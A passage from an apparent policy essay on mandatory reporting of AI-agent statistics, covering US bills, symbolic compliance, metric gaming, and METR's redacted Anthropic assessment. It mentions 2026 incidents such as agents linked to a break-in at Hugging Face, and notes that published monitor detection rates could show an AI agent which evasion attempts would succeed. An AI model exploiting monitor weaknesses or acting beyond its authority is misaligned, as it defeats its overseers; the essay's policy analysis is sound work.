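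Some decisions may be too important for any allowance. Pistillo and colleagues, who want companies to say which decisions they reserve for people, suggest that a government body draw up a common list. It could include releasing a model, weakening the oversight of agents, or pausing development because of a risk. A law could reserve these decisions for people and treat every breach as an incident. Inspectors could then establish a violation by proving a single breach, without an average or a sample. They would still need to test whether the people who sign off are actually making the decisions.

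### Four proposals in the United States

None of the four main proposals is law as of early December 2026. California's proposal began with *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18. In it, he asked the Government Operations Agency for advice on placing auditors inside AI companies, verifying the companies' safety documents, building a "kill switch" for AI models, and widening the definition of incidents that companies must report. He did not ask about automation levels. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, the agency's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended mandatory reporting similar to the automation figures that Anthropic publishes voluntarily. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "transparency into automated AI R&D" but does not mention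 the scale.

Pistillo and colleagues want a federal task force to write the reporting standard they propose. The other two proposals are bills in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with bipartisan support, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to committee on July 23. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in August, and PRIA's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a bill-tracking page, lists no later action.

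| Proposal | Who would report what | To whom | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California report | AI companies would report automation levels (according to Pistillo and colleagues) and more kinds of safety incident | The governor's announcement does not say | The governor's announcement does not say |
| Pistillo and colleagues' standard | Leading AI companies would report automation levels by type of task, agents' access to computing power, detection rates, correction times and the decisions they reserve for people | Government, directly or through companies' published safety reports | Everything or nothing, depending on the route |
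| FRONTIER Act | Developers of the most powerful models would report serious incidents, and the larger ones would also report risks from internal use | The Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask | Safety plans, redacted audits and reports on new models, but not incident reports |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Developers that sign a federal testing agreement would report how far AI did the research behind the model under test, including without human review | The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on request | Nothing that the bill requires |

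California's recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Such a binding limit needs a measure that changes before AI reaches that point. In August 2026 Anthropic rated none of its research as fully autonomous, so a cap on full autonomy alone would not have restricted any of that research, even though the share led by AI was rising quickly. A cap on the computing power that agents control could take effect earlier.

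Legislation in California may also take time. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. But Moses points out that California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency clause would avoid the delay but requires a two-thirds vote.

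#### Incidents without exposure in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Losing control of a model would count even if no harm followed. Companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million in revenue, would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally at least every three months.

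From 2028 the department would give Congress and the president a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about the incidents. The bill's reporting section does not require agent-hours, review rates or automation levels. If incidents rose from eight in one year to 16 in the next while the companies' agents worked four times as many hours, the rate per agent-hour would have halved. Without the hours, Congress might conclude that AI companies were becoming more dangerous.

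This gap would be easy to fill. The bill lets a new under secretary of commerce set the format of companies' reports, and that power may be broad enough to require exposure figures in the quarterly summaries. Writing the requirement into the law would be safer. Companies already count agents' running time, so the extra cost would be small, though they would need a common rule for idle agents.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a serious risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A preliminary order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. No agent statistic would trigger an order automatically. That is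 sensible, given how untested the statistics are, but it also means that a gradual loss of oversight would probably not justify an order until it made a specific disaster imminent.

The same summary says that states could not impose new requirements on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits or incident reports. This would probably block California from requiring reports of automation levels. Congress could therefore pass a strong reporting law and still leave the country with less information about agents than California alone would have collected. Newsroom America reports that Newsom wants Congress to treat the state's framework as a minimum. Anyone who supports both proposals should ask for the federal bill to include automation levels or an exception that lets states require them.

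#### An estimate of work without human review

Only one of the two bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), mentions a statistic on unsupervised activity. NIST could agree to test a model before release only if its developer accepted a duty to answer questions about how much AI had helped to build it. The director could ask for an estimate of to what extent AI did this work "without human review", and for the method behind the estimate. NIST would also have to test whether the model could do AI research by itself.

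In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by his office, Whitesides says Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast AI companies are handing over research. The bill would help only with companies that choose to have their models tested. A company that disliked the questions could decline the testing agreement, and the government would then lose the test results as well as the answers.

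The answers might also be hard to compare. Companies could supply whatever measure they already keep, so one might report agent workdays and another its share of AI-written code. "Without human review" could mean that nobody read the code before an agent ran it, or that nobody ever read it. NIST could reduce this problem by sending every developer the same questions. Its director would have to assess trends in what AI can do, and consistent answers would make that easier, but the bill does not require them.

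#### What the proposals leave out

All four proposals apply to companies that develop AI, so none would collect figures from the banks, hospitals and travel companies that use agents. A safety regulator could learn much more about AI research from them, but they would do little to help an insurer that needs the error rate of payment agents, or a court that wants to know how most travel companies supervise bookings. To get those figures, a government would need to survey businesses that use agents, or ask insurers to pool their claims data with the matching exposure data.

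### Public figures or confidential reports

Using the figures in liability law depends mainly on their being published. Safety rules mostly don't require publication, because inspectors can act on confidential figures, though insurers, customers and courts often can't. A court can usually order a company to hand over its own records, but to compare that company with its industry, the court needs figures that other companies have published or shared. A company also has no notice of a danger that appears only in someone else's confidential report.

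The best reason to keep figures confidential is that the most informative ones could help someone evade oversight. If an AI company published that its monitors catch 95% of attempts to steal data but only 40% of attempts to tamper with test results, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that read the report could tell which was more likely to succeed. A government given the same breakdown in confidence could use it to demand better monitoring. Companies would also share more in confidence, since they would not be revealing their research plans to competitors.

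The best reason for publication is that only one agency sees confidential reports. If that agency is short of staff, or its leaders would rather not act, nobody else knows there is anything to act on. In several of the 2026 incidents, outsiders disclosed the agents' actions before the AI company did. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the dependence on one agency by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports too. They could also sue companies that failed to file, though they would still have to notice that a report was missing.

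Publishing only anonymized totals is a weak compromise when few companies report. If two companies have 20 incidents between them, each can subtract its own and learn the other's number. Everyone else sees only the total, so customers and insurers lose the comparison they need most. They cannot tell whether the incidents were evenly divided or one company had 19 of them.

A better division is by level of detail. Each company could publish its number of incidents, exposure, overall detection rate and typical correction time, along with the methods it used. It could give only the government the breakdown by type of error and the list of projects that agents run almost alone. An overall detection rate would help an attacker little but would still let outsiders see whether the company was improving.

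Companies will sometimes want to withhold even these figures. The FRONTIER Act has a reasonable procedure for the documents it makes companies publish, and legislators could extend that procedure to agent statistics. A company may remove information to protect trade secrets or security, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, keep the original for five years, and send the government a complete copy.

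## Preventing reports that comply on paper but inform no one

Companies can all file their figures on time without anyone learning whether people still oversee their AI agents. Critics of reporting rules have good evidence that filings can become this uninformative, some of it from rules about AI. But published figures have also changed what companies do, most clearly when outsiders did some of the measuring and someone with power over the company read the results.

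### How procedures come to stand for compliance

The best-developed account of symbolic compliance comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it. According to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, employers had to decide for themselves what the law meant and how to measure their compliance. Many introduced measures that outsiders could see, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures.

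These often did little for employees. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes employers that gave the new offices no real authority, and others that introduced performance reviews but failed to notice when managers used them to cover up discrimination. Lawyers still reassured employers that the procedures would protect them in court, and then argued the same to judges.

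Edelman called the result legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law is supposed to govern come to shape what counts as obeying it. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues traced this through a representative sample of federal discrimination rulings from the 35 years after the act. Some judges only mentioned a grievance procedure, and some treated it as relevant to the case. Others deferred to it, inferring that the employer had not discriminated, and did not ask whether the procedure worked. Judges deferred more often as the procedures spread.

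Using the same rulings, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. Employers with good procedures may also have had stronger cases, so deference may not explain the whole difference. The difference was greatest among liberal judges, who otherwise favored employees more than conservative judges did. Apparently, even judges who support a law's aims can mistake a procedure for the result. One explanation is that judges can't see what an employer intended, so they use the procedures they can see as a mental shortcut.

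Human oversight is just as hard to see from outside. Suppose a law requires travel companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of agents that make payments. A company appoints a head of agent oversight, adopts a policy, and reports every quarter that staff approved all payments above $1,000. If an agent then pays for the wrong hotel, a judge or inspector could easily take all this as proof of care, even if staff approve every payment they see. Even a regulator who is very worried about AI might be reassured just as easily.

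Independent assessments can make the same mistake if they rely on what companies publish. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators of whether a company deploys agents in ways that help society cope when they fail, and applies them to Microsoft's public documents. Its examples of helpful steps include monitoring tools, acceptable use policies and advice on keeping people involved. An advantage of this method is that anyone can repeat the assessment. But the documents can only show that a company offers a monitoring tool, not whether customers ever catch an error with it.

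In a review of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), Kimberly Krawiec picks out three causes of symbolic compliance from the book: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for organizations. The people who write a reporting rule can do something about the first two, but they have less influence over the third, since companies will pay for advice on any rule.

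### Why this is different from Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Under symbolic compliance, a company can satisfy the rule just by filing the report, without improving any figure. Goodhart's law applies when the company works hard to improve a figure, and that work makes the figure stop tracking what it was supposed to measure.

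For example, a rule might require people to review at least 90% of agent payments above $1,000. Suppose a company's agents make 100 payments a day between $1,000 and $2,000, and staff review 60 of them. The company could hire more reviewers, or it could tell its agents to split 34 of the unreviewed payments in two, so that each part falls below $1,000. Only 66 payments would then count, and the review rate would rise to 91% even though staff still review the same 60.

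A vague duty invites symbolic compliance, but replacing it with a precise target can give companies something to game. Legislators can reduce both dangers by defining exactly what companies must count without setting a level they must reach. Companies would still have some reason to game the figures, because customers and reporters would compare them. They should therefore also report a second figure that the obvious trick doesn't improve. In this example, it could be the total value of payments that nobody reviewed, which stays the same when the company splits them.

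### California's count of zero

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to publish a yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. These systems assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's housing, job or health care. Many of them are not agents, but agencies have to report how far they let software make important decisions, so the law is a close test of how a duty to report on agents might work.

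CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* (2025) reported that about 200 agencies had declared no high-risk AI. Other public records contradicted them. Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* points out that the corrections department had used software called COMPAS for at least a decade to score how likely prisoners were to reoffend. The employment department's fraud detection system paused benefits for 600,000 people over the 2020 holidays.

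Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson requested the data behind the first inventory and received one spreadsheet. The column for whether each agency used such a system contained "no" in every row. They saw no sign that the department had asked anything further (*Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use*, CalMatters, 2026).

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, including COMPAS. Agencies had used some of them for years, so the rise from zero to six mostly reflects better reporting. Anyone who read the two inventories as a trend would have wrongly concluded that California had suddenly begun to automate important decisions.

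The department attributes the higher count to more thorough checks, including meetings with agencies. But it describes interviewing only agencies that reported a high-risk system. Ten agencies first reported one, and six withdrew their entries after deciding their systems didn't meet the definition. Such interviews can identify entries that don't belong in the inventory, but not entries that are missing. Agencies that had answered "no" could choose to send in a late entry.

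Copeland and Glaberson name two systems they think are still missing. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people with low incomes. Each agency decides whether its own systems count. The law sets no penalty for a wrong answer and does not cover the courts or the University of California.

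From this, Copeland and Glaberson conclude that transparency is the wrong way to regulate these systems, because it accepts that agencies will use them and then builds a bureaucracy around them. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that self-reporting fails when nobody checks it. Publication also did some good here, because reporters could compare the published count of zero with other records and show that it was implausible. Nobody has shown that this caused the better count a year later, but if the department had kept the first inventory confidential, few people could have challenged it.

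### New York's unticked box

Employers in New York must notify the state before large layoffs. Since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation.

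This zero could be closer to the truth than California's. The researcher Frazier notes in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* that the notices cover only mass layoffs. The companies Anthropic interviewed mostly cut back by hiring less, and an employer that only leaves jobs unfilled doesn't have to file a notice.

But employers also have reasons not to tick the box. When layoffs have several causes, an employer can honestly call AI a minor one, and ticking the box might bring bad publicity. Frazier adds that the method works only if employers identify the cause and report it accurately. New York can't tell from the forms alone whether AI caused no mass layoffs or employers preferred not to mention it.

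A question about facts would be harder to avoid than one about causes. The form could ask whether software had taken over any of the affected employees' tasks in the past year, and which ones. An employer could answer without conceding that AI caused the layoffs, and former employees could contradict a false answer. The total would include many layoffs in which software played little part, so officials would have to treat it as an upper bound, but that would still be more informative than 160 empty boxes.

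### What readers could learn from a redacted assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was voluntary, and METR's staff saw far more than any form would collect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for over 11 weeks, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

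Readers could still learn the main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

Readers could also examine Anthropic's index, which combines its models' scores on many tests. METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When other developers' models were included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models. The range was wide enough for a careful reader to see that the published evidence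 alone was a fairly weak basis for "about twice as fast".

Readers learned much less about whether the acceleration would continue. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes. A legislator deciding how quickly to act would probably care more about future acceleration than about the past year's rate, and would have to accept METR's conclusion without seeing the analysis.

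METR's assessment still had some value, because METR had shown it would disagree with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey in that report provided little evidence, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Unlike the deferential judges in Edelman's research, METR had examined the company's case for itself.

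Outsiders also learned how a public report can differ from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

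A report without redactions isn't necessarily more informative. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report, however, so they had less to reveal. A company may remove more when an evaluator sees more, though not always. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, and METR stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

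In Britain, a parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full November assessment. The company refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, cites the risk of helping competitors and accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A confidential copy would largely address the concern about competitors, unless Anthropic expects the committee to leak it.

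### Evidence that public figures change conduct

For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the favorite example of disclosure that works. In January 1998, Los Angeles County started giving restaurants A, B or C cards to put in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) used differences in when cities within the county adopted the rules and whether they made display mandatory. They found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to favor restaurants with better grades. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

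The evidence that the grades reduced illness has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterward anyway. They applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same "effect". The higher scores could also have come from either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors.

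In an earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades didn't help diners choose between them. In New York City, a good score was a poor predictor of how clean the restaurant would be at later inspections.

Report cards on heart surgery changed conduct, but they probably harmed patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. Patients were better matched to hospitals, but surgeons also operated on healthier patients. Overall, treatment cost more and patients did worse, especially the sickest, at least in the short run.

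A surgeon who avoids very sick patients can report a lower death rate while more people die. Suppose 90 patients each have a 1% chance of dying in surgery, and ten very ill patients each have a 10% chance of dying with an operation and a 20% chance without one. A surgeon who operates on all 100 should expect 1.9 deaths, a rate of 1.9%. A surgeon who turns away the ten should expect to report a rate of 1%, but expected deaths among the 100 rise to 2.9.

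The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but the adjustment depended on what hospitals recorded. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the recorded share of New York's bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from about 7% to 17% in two years. Some of the rise may have corrected earlier underreporting, but either way it made the surgeons' results look better. Dranove and colleagues could see the harm because they followed everyone who had a heart attack, including patients who did not have surgery.

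The most encouraging evidence comes from mines. Since 2010, American law has required mine owners that file reports with the federal securities regulator to include their safety records, even though these were already public on a government website. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labor productivity fell by about 0.9%. Mines report their own injuries and could have hidden some, but federal inspectors issue the citations, so the fall in both makes a real improvement more likely.

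The audience for the mines' records changed, but the information in them was not new. Christensen and colleagues found signs that investors reacted to the information. Research on civil rights law also supports holding someone accountable for a result. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that employers promoted more women and minorities to management under government agreements with goals and timetables. Diversity training and diversity evaluations achieved little.

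### How agent statistics would do

Agent statistics share some of the features that worked for mines and several of the weaknesses of the surgery report cards. The table shows who could act on each figure and how a company could improve that figure without overseeing its agents better.

| Figure | Who could act on it | How a company could make it look better | What would expose that |
|---|---|---|---|
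| Agent-hours, used to calculate incident rates | Insurers | Leave idle agents running | Computing bills |
| Share of research that AI leads | Regulators and legislators | Leave small tasks to people, or rate tasks lower | Ratings from the staff who did the work |
| Review rate | Business customers and regulators | Approve work without reading it | Planted errors |
| Detection rate | Insurers and regulators | Plant easy errors | Errors that an outsider chooses |
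| Time to correction | Business customers and regulators | Close cases before fixing them | Complaints that arrive after the closing date |
| Incident rate | Insurers, investors and customers | Look less hard for incidents | Reports from the people affected |

A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere. Similarly, a business could choose the payment agent with the lower error rate, and an insurer could charge more to cover the worse one. But no customer chooses between AI companies' internal research processes. The main readers of figures on those processes would be governments, and so far no government agency has a duty to respond to them.

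The mine study suggests one way to find more readers. Johnson notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are going public, so they will have to report to investors. If those reports included agent incidents, investors would see them, and a false statement could expose the company to lawsuits. But pressure from investors would help only in some cases. They would dislike a break-in that leads to a lawsuit, but they might welcome news that AI leads more of the research, even if people were checking less of it.

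Harm to outsiders is the hardest to hide, because the victims can report it themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems before OpenAI had connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents. A traveler who is booked on the wrong ticket by an AI agent will complain, whatever the agent's owner reports. An agent that quietly spoils an experiment inside an AI company leaves no outside victim, so figures on internal agents depend much more on tests and inspectors. The figure for the share of research that AI leads has the weakest outside check, because at Anthropic the company's own model assigns the ratings.

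Companies can also influence which cases enter a figure, as the surgeons did. Suppose a financial regulator collects error rates for payments that agents make. A bank could have an employee click "send" on the riskiest ones and report them as human payments. The regulator can prevent this the way Dranove and colleagues did, by counting errors across all payments, including those reported as human. If errors rise across the bank while its agents' reported error rate falls, the regulator has reason to check whether the bank is reporting agents' payments as human ones.

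A figure is also useless for comparison if everyone scores the same, as in San Diego. Most companies could probably report a review rate above 95% if they could define "review" themselves. A regulator could check for this with little work by calculating a proposed figure from a few companies' past records before requiring it from all of them. If those companies all scored about the same, planted errors might show whether they were equally careful or a high score was too easy to get.

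### Writing a rule that produces information

California asked each agency whether it had a high-risk system, so the agency had to interpret the law before it could answer. The state could instead ask whether any software gives staff a score or recommendation about a named person, and then decide which systems are high-risk. An auditor could check the agency's answers, and one office would apply the same definition to every agency.

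The same method works for agents. If a rule requires companies to report what share of payments received "meaningful human review", every company will define the term differently. It is better to ask how many payments above $1,000 a person opened before the money left, how many that person could still have stopped, and how many they rejected. Precise questions become outdated as agents change, so for a year after each revision the regulator should collect answers to both the old and new versions.

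A report of zero needs more explanation than any other answer. The organization should have to state where it looked, who looked, and which systems it considered and ruled out. The form should also distinguish "we looked and found none" from "we did not look" and "we cannot tell", since New York's empty box could mean any of the three. Providing these details might take an honest organization an hour or two, and would give an auditor specific claims to test.

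The regulator should then audit a random sample of the organizations that reported no systems. In California's second inventory, 175 agencies answered the survey and only four ended up with systems on the list, which leaves 171 reporting none. If 17 of those answers were wrong, auditing 20 of the agencies would give the state about a 90% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. Penalties should fall on organizations that failed to look, because managers have little reason to look hard if they can get in trouble for reporting a system but not for a false "no".

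Every figure about a procedure should come with one about results. A company that reports how many payments its staff reviewed should also report how many wrong payments customers had to reverse. Ideally, the second figure comes from someone else, such as a bank, which already knows how many payments its customers dispute, or an insurer, which knows what it paid out.

Before an assessment like METR's starts, the company and the evaluator could agree on a short list of findings that the company can't remove. The list might include the main estimate, its range, and whether the evidence still withheld makes the evaluator more or less worried. Companies will agree more easily at that stage because they don't yet know what the evaluator will find. Readers would also learn more from a missing number if they knew the company had promised to publish it.

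Finally, the requirement to report each figure should expire, perhaps three years after companies first report it, unless the regulator can name decisions it used the figure for. Dropping unused figures would save companies work and leave officials with fewer numbers to read. In the United States, federal agencies already need fresh approval at least every three years for most of the information they collect from the public. Such renewals can turn into paperwork, so the regulator should have to cite a particular inspection, rule or budget for which it used the figure.

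Some useful figures, such as early-warning indicators, will lead to no action for years. For these, the regulator could show instead that it had compared each new figure with a threshold it had written down in advance. Expiry dates can also end reports that people still want. In 1995 Congress passed a law that ended many regular reports to Congress about four years later, including the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report on monetary policy. Congress had to pass another law in 2000 to restore that report. A regulator could avoid this by announcing each expiry a year ahead and asking the figure's readers whether they still use it.
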